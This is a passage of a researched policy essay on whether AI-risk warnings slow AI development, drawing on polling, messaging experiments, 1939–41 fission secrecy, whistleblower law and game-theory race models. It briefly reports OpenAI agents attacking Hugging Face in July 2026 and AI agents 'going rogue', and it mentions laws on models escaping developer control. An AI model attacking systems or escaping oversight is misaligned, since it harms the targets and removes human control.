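That attack may explain much of what followed. It led OpenAI to pause parts of its work on frontier models, which public warnings had not done. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, calls the September conversation "absurd and irresponsible", but also recalls that a podcast listener had scolded him some weeks earlier for not speaking up for people who were terrified of AI. Coxon told Mills that recent cyber incidents had made the danger evident. Amodei named the attack and AI's growing ability to build its successors among his reasons for wanting a slower pace. Geo News' *US lawmakers call for new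 AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) reports that the lawmakers' alarm followed cases of AI agents going rogue and the departure of several safety experts.

Polling suggests that the attack alone was not enough to move public opinion. According to Johnston, the polling firm Blue Rose Research found that the importance the public attached to AI rose more in one week of September than in the whole previous year, which included the attack. If the attack alone had moved opinion, most of the rise should have come in July and August.

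The comparison has two weaknesses. It would miss a surge of concern in July that had faded by September, and other startling news came out during the same days in September. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and on the day Coxon resigned it announced that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous open questions in mathematics. Some people who began to think more about AI that week may have been impressed rather than frightened.

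The attack probably made the warnings believable, and Coxon's post prompted people to talk about it. If he had kept quiet, the attack would still have happened and OpenAI would still have paused some work, but Congress might have taken longer to respond.

### What risk messages do to their readers

Experiments can separate the effect of a message from the effects of other news. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 different people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

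Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. The first group read about existential risks, the second about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In some experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be.

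Headlines about existential risk made participants rate AI as slightly more capable of causing catastrophe. On a scale of 1 to 5, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 6% to 7% of the scale's range. On a scale of 1 to 10, the rise was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

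Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether such headlines distract people from present harms, and found no consistent sign that they do. In the second experiment, participants who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of significance after correction. In the third and larger experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. In every group, participants considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

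People who worry about jobs or misinformation also vote for restrictions, so if talk of extinction drew attention away from those worries, it could weaken one source of pressure to slow research while adding another. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, complains generally that such talk hides economic and social risks. The experiments are evidence against this for ordinary readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes in its review of this research that the experiments leave open whether legislators and funders, who have limited time and money, neglect some harms to deal with others.

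The experiments also do not show whether warnings lead to political action. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about AI policy and invited some to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article reports effects only for beliefs about risks. A person can believe that AI is more dangerous without wanting a law against it. Reading the headlines was also much weaker exposure than the public had in September 2026, when insiders repeated the warnings for weeks. Gardels (2026), in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, argues that such admissions from company leaders make the public more anxious. The experiments could not test this because they varied the content of the warnings, not who gave them.

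### Laws that followed

Some public concern has become law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns about such dangers. The act covers the possibility that a model escapes its developer's control. Legislators probably would not have written that provision without years of warnings about the risk. New York adopted a similar law, which Bores sponsored, in December 2025.

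These laws do little to slow research directly. The California act does not cap the size of training runs or make companies wait between models. Companies must write documents and file reports, which takes staff time but is a small expense compared with training a model. The act took effect in January 2026, yet METR estimated in October that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Progress might have been faster still without the law, but no available measure of AI progress shows any sign of delay.

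Laws on incident reporting and whistleblower protection could matter more later. A government that receives incident reports has better grounds for ordering a company to stop, and a protected employee can reveal a danger without first resigning. But these laws would slow research only if someone used them to do so.

### How alarm can backfire

Public alarm could also make restraint harder if AI risk becomes a partisan issue. The online essay *AI scares and changing public beliefs* points to climate change, where half of the American public grew more sceptical of human-caused warming even as evidence and expert opinion converged. The essay urges people who warn about AI to prevent the same split. Trump's September posts are the sort of thing it warns against, since he grouped those who want guardrails on AI with those who warned about climate change, which he also calls a hoax.

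A second fear is violence, which can also discredit peaceful critics. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discusses an attack whose perpetrator drew on the same writings about doom that had inspired Altman to found OpenAI. AI safety groups condemned the attack, but some members of the public celebrated it. The article suggests that such an attack may have been foreseeable, because a small technical community had warned of the danger before building a broad movement that could channel people's anger into political action.

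Warnings can also become less persuasive if the danger is slow to arrive. Coxon wrote that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, many people may conclude that the worry was foolish, even if more capable systems have made the risk greater by then.

Katja Grace, who led the 2024 survey of AI researchers that Alexander cites, thinks her colleagues are too nervous about public alarm. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), published in November, she argues that stopping dangerous AI soon is far more important than avoiding too much regulation. She thinks a badly designed rule would most likely slow AI by accident, which would do very little harm compared with regulating too weakly. She also doubts that a halt would become permanent, and compares people who fear this to someone on fire who refuses to let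 anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She says some people treat the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god" that one might awaken, but she does not think involving the public is very dangerous.

Her first argument, that unintended slowing does little harm, will not persuade someone who considers catastrophe very unlikely or expects AI to cure diseases soon. Her first two points also address the fear that alarm will slow research too much. The climate comparison raises the opposite problem, that one party will oppose any limit on AI because the other supports it. That had not happened by September 2026, when Cruz and Luna, both Republicans, called for action on AI in the same week that Trump dismissed the danger.

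## What happens when researchers stay silent

The best-documented attempt by scientists to keep quiet about a technology they feared began in early 1939. Physicists had just learned that a neutron can split the nucleus of a uranium atom, a process called fission. If each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, a chain reaction would follow, and perhaps a bomb. The physicists withheld results, which differs from keeping quiet about risk, but their letters and telegrams show how a group tries to agree on silence and what outsiders can learn from that silence.

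### Szilard's appeal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructs Szilard's campaign for secrecy from private papers and interviews. In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work and found scientific secrecy alien. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard raised the idea again in New York in January 1939.

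On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. He warned that fission might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and said he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and mentioned that he was working on fission, but he did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

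Szilard, Fermi and their colleagues had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on March 16, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to delay printing. When the French paper appeared, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible.

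On March 31 Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Laboratories would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them. The authors would share manuscripts privately with cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists agreed to the plan. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that it would work but went along. A group in Washington promised to cooperate, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined too.

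Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and he and his colleagues expected nuclear power long before nuclear weapons. They feared that if they held back, others would publish first and they would lose the funding they needed. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. The Americans already seemed to be letting the secret out, because a press release had wrongly described a Washington result as the same discovery as the French team's. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history, the physicist Henry Smyth also attributes the refusal to an apparent American breach, but he blames a letter in the *Physical Review* whose authors had sent it in before all the Americans had joined the pact.

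The French published their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5) on April 22. A British physicist soon warned his government, and German physicists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes in both countries. Silence would probably have only caused a delay, since German chemists had discovered fission and German physicists could have measured the neutrons themselves.

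### The graphite figure

A nuclear reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Graphite was cheap enough to use by the ton, but nobody knew whether it absorbed too many neutrons. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that it absorbed very few. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, and Fermi lost his temper. Fermi kept it quiet after George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist who had earlier thought secrecy hopeless, also asked him to.

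In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured neutron absorption in graphite and concluded that it was too high. *Piles of piles* (2020) recounts that the German programme turned to heavy water from Norway, a supply that Allied bombing and commando raids repeatedly disrupted. On this view, Bothe made a serious mistake that Fermi's figure would have exposed. Weart thinks publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

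Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this. They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data and found that Fermi and Bothe had used the same wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, which threw off both men's absorption figures by roughly 20%. Impurities in the graphite made a larger difference. Boron absorbs neutrons strongly, and Bothe's graphite contained impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron, against 1.4 to 3.4 for the American samples. The Americans could make graphite from an unusually pure petroleum coke found in Pennsylvania. The main German manufacturer used imported American coke until January 1940, but later had to use worse feedstocks, including coke from coal. Bothe was therefore right that the graphite he had was impractical.

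If Park and colleagues are right, the Germans would have learned from Fermi's figure that purer graphite could work, but they would still have lacked the coke to make it. They also had part of the answer already, because another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months of Bothe's experiment, though Bothe apparently never learned of the result directly. Silence may have helped by leaving Bothe's conclusion unchallenged, but it was probably not what stopped the Germans from building a graphite reactor.

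Silence also misled allies. The French physicists who escaped to Britain in 1940 were committed to heavy water, and according to Weart, the British followed them and considered carbon an unlikely choice.

### The committee that screened papers

People willing to keep a secret can still give it away if they don't know which facts are dangerous. In late May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. But on June 15 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the same process because they had not seen its connection with fission.

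British scientists protested, and their complaints helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who was already asking American journals to let a committee screen papers on fission. Editors sent doubtful papers to Breit. He usually circulated them to his committee, and then he told the editors which ones to hold back. The committee promised to publish withheld papers eventually with their original dates, so that authors would not lose credit. Szilard had also suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications they needed for their careers. The government had left the matter to the scientists, and Smyth congratulated them on their "complete cooperation" in a voluntary scheme.

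Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because France was falling to the German army. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Breit also needed agreement only from the editors of the main journals in one country, whereas Szilard had needed it from every capable laboratory in several. War work soon occupied most American physicists anyway, leaving few papers to screen.

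### The missing papers

The scheme was publicly known during the war. TIME reported on the "voluntary censorship" of American scientific journals and noted that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one.

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov (also spelled Flerov) noticed the gap too. He had been trying to persuade his colleagues and the government to restart nuclear research, which had stopped when Germany invaded. He found no new American papers on nuclear physics and correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. A 1995 New York Review of Books article on David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb recounts the episode.

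Flyorov's letter may have made little difference. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. Soviet spies had meanwhile obtained a British report concluding that an atomic bomb was feasible, which gave Stalin much stronger evidence than the missing papers. The Americans had kept the graphite figure and the route to plutonium secret, but the missing papers revealed that they were hiding important work.

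### Withholding in AI

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but declined to release the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released a much smaller version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already released a model of similar size in August, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

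OpenAI had described how GPT-2 worked, so anyone with enough money and skill could build a copy, and the delay lasted months at most. The company also spoke openly about the risk, explaining why it was holding the model back, and some critics accused it of seeking publicity.

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it, gave companies a more serious reason to withhold findings in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks in detail. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had found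 the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. This time the companies did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

They did announce the danger, after consulting the US government on what to disclose and when. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards. They also urged others to switch to those standards and brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Nobody can be expected to rush to replace working cryptography without knowing that something is wrong with it.

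A partial announcement also leaves people guessing. On December 2, three federal agencies said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate notice from one of them, the National Security Agency, called them "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that the companies did not say whether the weaknesses affect the mathematics behind bitcoin. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets.

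Rivals can learn from the announcement too. A foreign researcher now knows, as Flyorov did, that there is something to find, and also knows that two groups found it with AI. The companies presumably accepted this because they expected others to find the weaknesses anyway. They pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research.

These cases can show how long a technical secret lasts and how many people have to keep it, but they are not evidence that silence about risk would slow research. Withholding a technical fact, such as how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, can delay a rival who doesn't know it. Silence about risk withholds no such fact, because a rival can build AI without knowing that it may be dangerous.

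While Szilard was asking fellow fission scientists to withhold results, he also worked with Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt about the risk, and Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium. Such private warnings helped start the American bomb programme. If AI researchers stopped warning the public but kept briefing officials, governments might still race to develop AI, and voters would know less about why.

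### Could anyone stop the warnings?

Szilard's pact failed because one capable group disagreed. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the general problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose several people can each take some action on their own, and all of them want what is best for everyone. Each estimates the action's value with some random error. If the action is harmful, most of them may see this, but it will still happen if one person overestimates its value enough to take it. This becomes more likely as more people are able to act.

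If N people independently judge a harmful action, and each has a probability p of wrongly judging it to be good, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For example, if the action's true value is −1 and people's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each person has a 16% chance of misjudging it. The chance that somebody acts is then about 50% with four people, 58% with five and 97% with twenty.

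The same arithmetic applies to a promise of silence about AI risk. If 500 people each have an independent 1% chance of speaking out in a given year, the chance that all of them stay silent that year is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. On average, five would speak out. Even if each person's chance fell to 0.1%, the chance that everyone stayed silent would be only 61% over one year and 8% over five.

The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that people decide independently whether to speak. Suppose a legal threat silences everyone in half of all years, and each person has a 2% chance of speaking in each of the other years. The average chance is still 1%, but complete silence now happens about half the time. Influence between people can also make silence less likely, since one resignation may encourage others. In practice, far more than five people a year speak out, as the signatures on *Pacing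 the Frontier* show. Complete silence would also require academics, novelists and foreign scientists to keep quiet.

The warnings may still be right. In the model, somebody also nearly always acts when the action is good, so people speaking out is weak evidence about whether they should. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that someone tempted to act alone should compare reasoning with others, demand stronger evidence, or defer to a majority vote. In one version of their model, the best threshold for acting rises from 0.54 with two people to 1 with four. They also mention arrangements that have restrained people from acting alone, such as screening by journals and the 1974 pause in genetic engineering.

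Bostrom and colleagues raise whistleblowing as an objection to their own argument. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues reply, among other things, that the vote might include people affected by the decision, as well as those able to leak. This matters for AI companies, whose employees chose to work there and often own stock. Most employees might prefer silence even when most of the public would want to be told. The online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further than the objection and defends acting alone in most cases. Bostrom and colleagues concede that unilateral action may have done more good than harm historically, but suspect that people remember its successes better than its failures.

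### Legal protection for whistleblowers

Employers can make each person less likely to speak by threatening to fire them, sue them or take away their stock. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies not to punish people for criticism about risk. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers they worried about came from legal activity.

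California's 2025 law on frontier AI partly fills this gap. It bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who reasonably believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. This protection applies even if no one has broken a law. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company.

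The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, and only when they report to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. An engineer who trains models and posts a warning online, as Jacob Coxon did, would probably have to rely on other laws. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 was broader and also covered contractors.

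Under European Union rules, a worker who reports a breach of EU law can go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if there is reason to fear imminent danger to the public. The EU's AI Act extends these rules to breaches of the act itself. A worker who fears a danger that breaches no rule may still be unprotected.

These laws make complete silence harder to enforce, but they mostly direct warnings to officials. A government that wanted less public alarm without losing information might find this attractive. Much would then depend on whether the officials acted on those warnings.

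### What silence would cost

People learn from accidents only if somebody describes them. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI published a report admitting it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Other companies running similar agents could check whether they would have reacted faster. Such breaches also led some technology and government leaders to renew calls for curbs on AI, so a company that didn't want curbs would have had a reason to stay silent.

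Silence would also make safety findings harder to publish, because researchers can't easily explain a test for dangerous behaviour without mentioning the danger. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes how the two companies tested each other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable in simulated misuse. Companies have little commercial reason to publish results that favour a rival or expose weaknesses in their own models.

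Regulators would depend more on what companies chose to tell them. Mandatory reports help. California, for example, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But legislators have to decide in advance what counts as an incident. A researcher who notices a new kind of problem may have no official way to report it, and a public warning is one way to get the definition changed.

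Companies would also stop learning what their rivals fear. In some models of technology races, competitors take greater risks when they learn how far their rivals have got, but learning that rivals are afraid is different from learning about their progress. Amodei and Altman let each other know of their fears in September 2026, when both publicly backed a slower pace.

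## Why competitors who want to slow down keep going

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause that all his rivals joined. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why coordination is hard when both men want the same thing.

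The usual answer comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe a collective action problem as one where everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes defecting is in its own interest. All three worked at OpenAI at the time.

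### A table for two companies

Suppose companies A and B must each choose to restrain their research or race. Let T be a company's payoff for racing while the other restrains, R its payoff if both restrain, P its payoff if both race, and S its payoff for restraining alone. The table uses T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, with A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
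| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Both companies can end up racing even if neither is reckless. A chief executive who prefers joint restraint can choose only her own company's action, which is the row of the table, and not the other company's, which is the column. Mutual promises of restraint don't help if they leave the payoffs unchanged. A fine of more than 2 units for racing would help, because restraint would then give a company the higher payoff whatever the other company did.

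Competition can reduce safety as well as speed up development. In the "race to the bottom" that Askell and colleagues describe, a company spends less on safety to get ahead, and its rivals cut their own safety spending to keep up. They end up in much the same order as before, but with more dangerous products. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues think that regulation, liability and customers keep them from racing to the bottom in the same way.

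*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies the prisoner's dilemma to states. In its formula, a state's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always becomes less secure. But the formula has no term for a catastrophe that would hurt both states, and if one is added, the game may no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

### When repetition sustains restraint

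Real companies choose repeatedly and can respond to what their rivals did last time. Suppose each company holds back until it detects a breach by the other, then races forever. Let d, the discount factor, be the value a company places on a payoff one period from now, as a fraction between 0 and 1 of the value it places on the same payoff today. A patient company has a d close to 1.

A company that always restrains gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total. A company that breaches gets T for the L periods before its rival detects the breach, and P in every period after that. This is worth [T(1 − dᴸ) + P·dᴸ]/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good if R ≥ T(1 − dᴸ) + P·dᴸ, which rearranges to

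dᴸ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the numbers in the table, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. This means d must be at least 0.5 if detection takes one period, about 0.84 if it takes four, and about 0.94 if it takes twelve, so when detection is slow, companies must be very patient for restraint to hold.

Detection may also be a matter of luck. Suppose that a rival notices a breach with probability q in each period. Breaching for one period gains T − R now. If the rival notices, the company loses R − P in every later period, a loss worth d(R − P)/(1 − d) today. Restraint holds if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

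q ≥ (T − R)(1 − d)/(d(R − P)).

q must be at least 0.25 when d = 0.8, but only 0.11 when d = 0.9, so patient companies can sustain restraint even if they usually miss a breach in any one period. This leaves open how anyone would detect a breach in practice.

All of this depends on punishing a company after it breaches, so it fails if one breach can win the race for good. Suppose one period of secret racing gives a company a permanent lead with probability w, and that lead is worth 5 in every later period. Otherwise the rival detects the breach and both get 1 from then on. With the same payoffs, restraint then requires d(1 − w) ≥ 0.5. If w is 0.2, d must be at least 0.625. If w is 0.5 or more, no company is patient enough to hold back, because d is always below 1.

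Recursive self-improvement could raise w, since a company with a small lead might use its AI to extend that lead. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game that companies play once. A known end date also undermines restraint. Nobody can punish a breach in the final period, so both companies race in it. Since both can foresee this, neither has a reason to hold back in the period before, and so on back to the start.

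*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows how such pressure can build up. In its experiment, pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game, gives the rules. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Every unsafe choice raised the player's chance of losing all winnings at the end, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

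The researchers concluded that unsafe play could come from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as a taste for risk. An important difference between the game and an AI race is that a player who took risks endangered only their own winnings, whereas a company that lost control of its AI could ruin its rivals too.

### When racing alone is worse than joint restraint

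If racing is dangerous enough, a company may prefer joint restraint even to racing alone. Suppose the payoff to a company is R = 4 if both companies show restraint, T = 3 if it races alone, P = 2 if both race, and S = 0 if it alone shows restraint.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A now prefers to restrain if B restrains and to race if B races. The situation is stable whether both restrain or both race, because neither company gains by changing its choice alone. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together.

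Let p be A's confidence that B will restrain. A's expected payoff is 4p from restraining and 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, from racing. Restraining is at least as good if 4p ≥ p + 2, so A restrains if it is at least two-thirds confident that B will. A company that is only 60% confident will race, even though it likes joint restraint best.

Researchers disagree about which payoff table fits AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, the answer depends on how the risk of disaster compares with the profit from further development. When the risk is relatively low, a company keeps going whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, the company prefers to stop if its rival stops, and otherwise to keep going.

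Taken literally, Hassabis's answer at the forum fits the assurance game, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would race if its rival paused. Amodei's answer fits both games, since in both, companies do better if they all hold back than if they all race.

### How talk of risk changes the game

Talk about risk can change the payoffs, or at least what companies believe they are. Suppose both companies in the first table become convinced that if either races, each suffers an expected loss of 3 units, because a catastrophe would hurt both. R stays at 3, but T falls to 2, P to −2 and S to −3. Racing alone is now worse than joint restraint, and a company restrains if it is at least 50% confident that the other will. An expected loss of less than 2 units would have left the prisoner's dilemma in place.

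The warning has to convince both companies. If only A believes it, B still gains from racing, whatever A does. A can foresee this, so it races as well.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about two states that could build superintelligence. Each state either pauses or races, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. The paper sets the benefit of winning safely at 1 and measures the harm from losing control against it.

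The formulas consider two evenly matched states, where the loser gets nothing and technological uncertainty is low. If the harm from losing control is below about 1.6, both states race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game, where each prefers to pause if the other does and to race if it doesn't. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state is well ahead, it can also happen that the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

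Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on the danger they perceive. They think this has been rising since 2023, and cite open letters, opinion polls and government summits on AI safety. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper's evidence is stronger for researchers and the public than for the people who would decide, and four months after publication, President Trump called the danger a hoax.

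Talking about risk can also change a company's confidence that others will hold back. Suppose the heads of A and B are both privately worried and both face the assurance game. If A doesn't know that B is worried, A may expect B to race, and so race too. Telling A in secret that B is worried may not be enough, because B doesn't know that A has been told. B still expects A to race, so B races, and A can predict this. A public statement solves the problem because each company hears it and knows that the other has heard it, which makes their worry common knowledge.

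Askell and colleagues write that common knowledge of a shared concern can be critical for starting cooperation, and that mistakenly believing others don't share it can do damage. They cite the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, whose many signatories committed to avoiding an arms race.

If no one discussed AI risk publicly, companies could still be afraid, but each would have to guess whether the others were. Executives could talk privately, but only the competitors in those conversations would know. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing itself is likely to promote secrecy, which makes public debate about the dangers harder.

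Talk alone may not persuade a sceptical rival. In the assurance game, even a company that plans to race gains by sounding worried and cooperative, because it gets 3 if its rival restrains itself and 2 if its rival races. Actions that require a sacrifice are more convincing. Anthropic's delay in training its next model is better evidence of its intentions than a speech would be, provided the company gives something up by delaying.

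Warning that everyone will suffer if anyone races makes racing less attractive, but warning that a reckless rival is about to win makes each company less confident that others will hold back, which can start the race being warned about.

According to Askell and colleagues, a company is more likely to hold back if it trusts the other more (a higher p), gains more from joint restraint (R), loses less when the other fails to reciprocate (S), gains less from racing alone (T), or suffers more when both race (P). A company that shows more trust also gives its rival a reason to do the same, so trust can grow on both sides, and distrust can grow in the same way.

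### Why knowing more about rivals can be dangerous

In the best-known formal model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

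A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose that n teams are competing and none knows any team's capability, including its own. Let s be the teams' safety level, e the enmity between them, and μ the importance of skill in winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s·e to it, so its expected gain is s·e·ε/μ. The team also had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only adds risk, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Safety therefore falls with more enmity or more teams, and it rises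 with μ because cutting safety helps a team less when skill matters more.

Armstrong and colleagues show that if every team knows every team's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, again capped at 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead at full enmity therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

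| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about their own and their rivals' capabilities raises the danger because teams can use it to judge when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader takes risks when it sees a rival close behind. Adding teams makes close races more common. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, though few of them could have competed at the frontier.

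There are exceptions. If teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot, adding teams makes disaster less likely, because a weak team that took risks is less likely to win. When skill matters little and enmity is low, full information can be safer than private information. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if both teams know each other's capabilities and 78% if each knows only its own.

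These results support secrecy about capabilities, not silence about risk, although a detailed warning about a company's newest model may also reveal how capable it is. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects, and acknowledge that secrecy can make trust harder to build. In their model of the race, teams choose once and can't respond to one another, which leaves out the main benefit of knowing what a rival is doing.

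### When companies can respond

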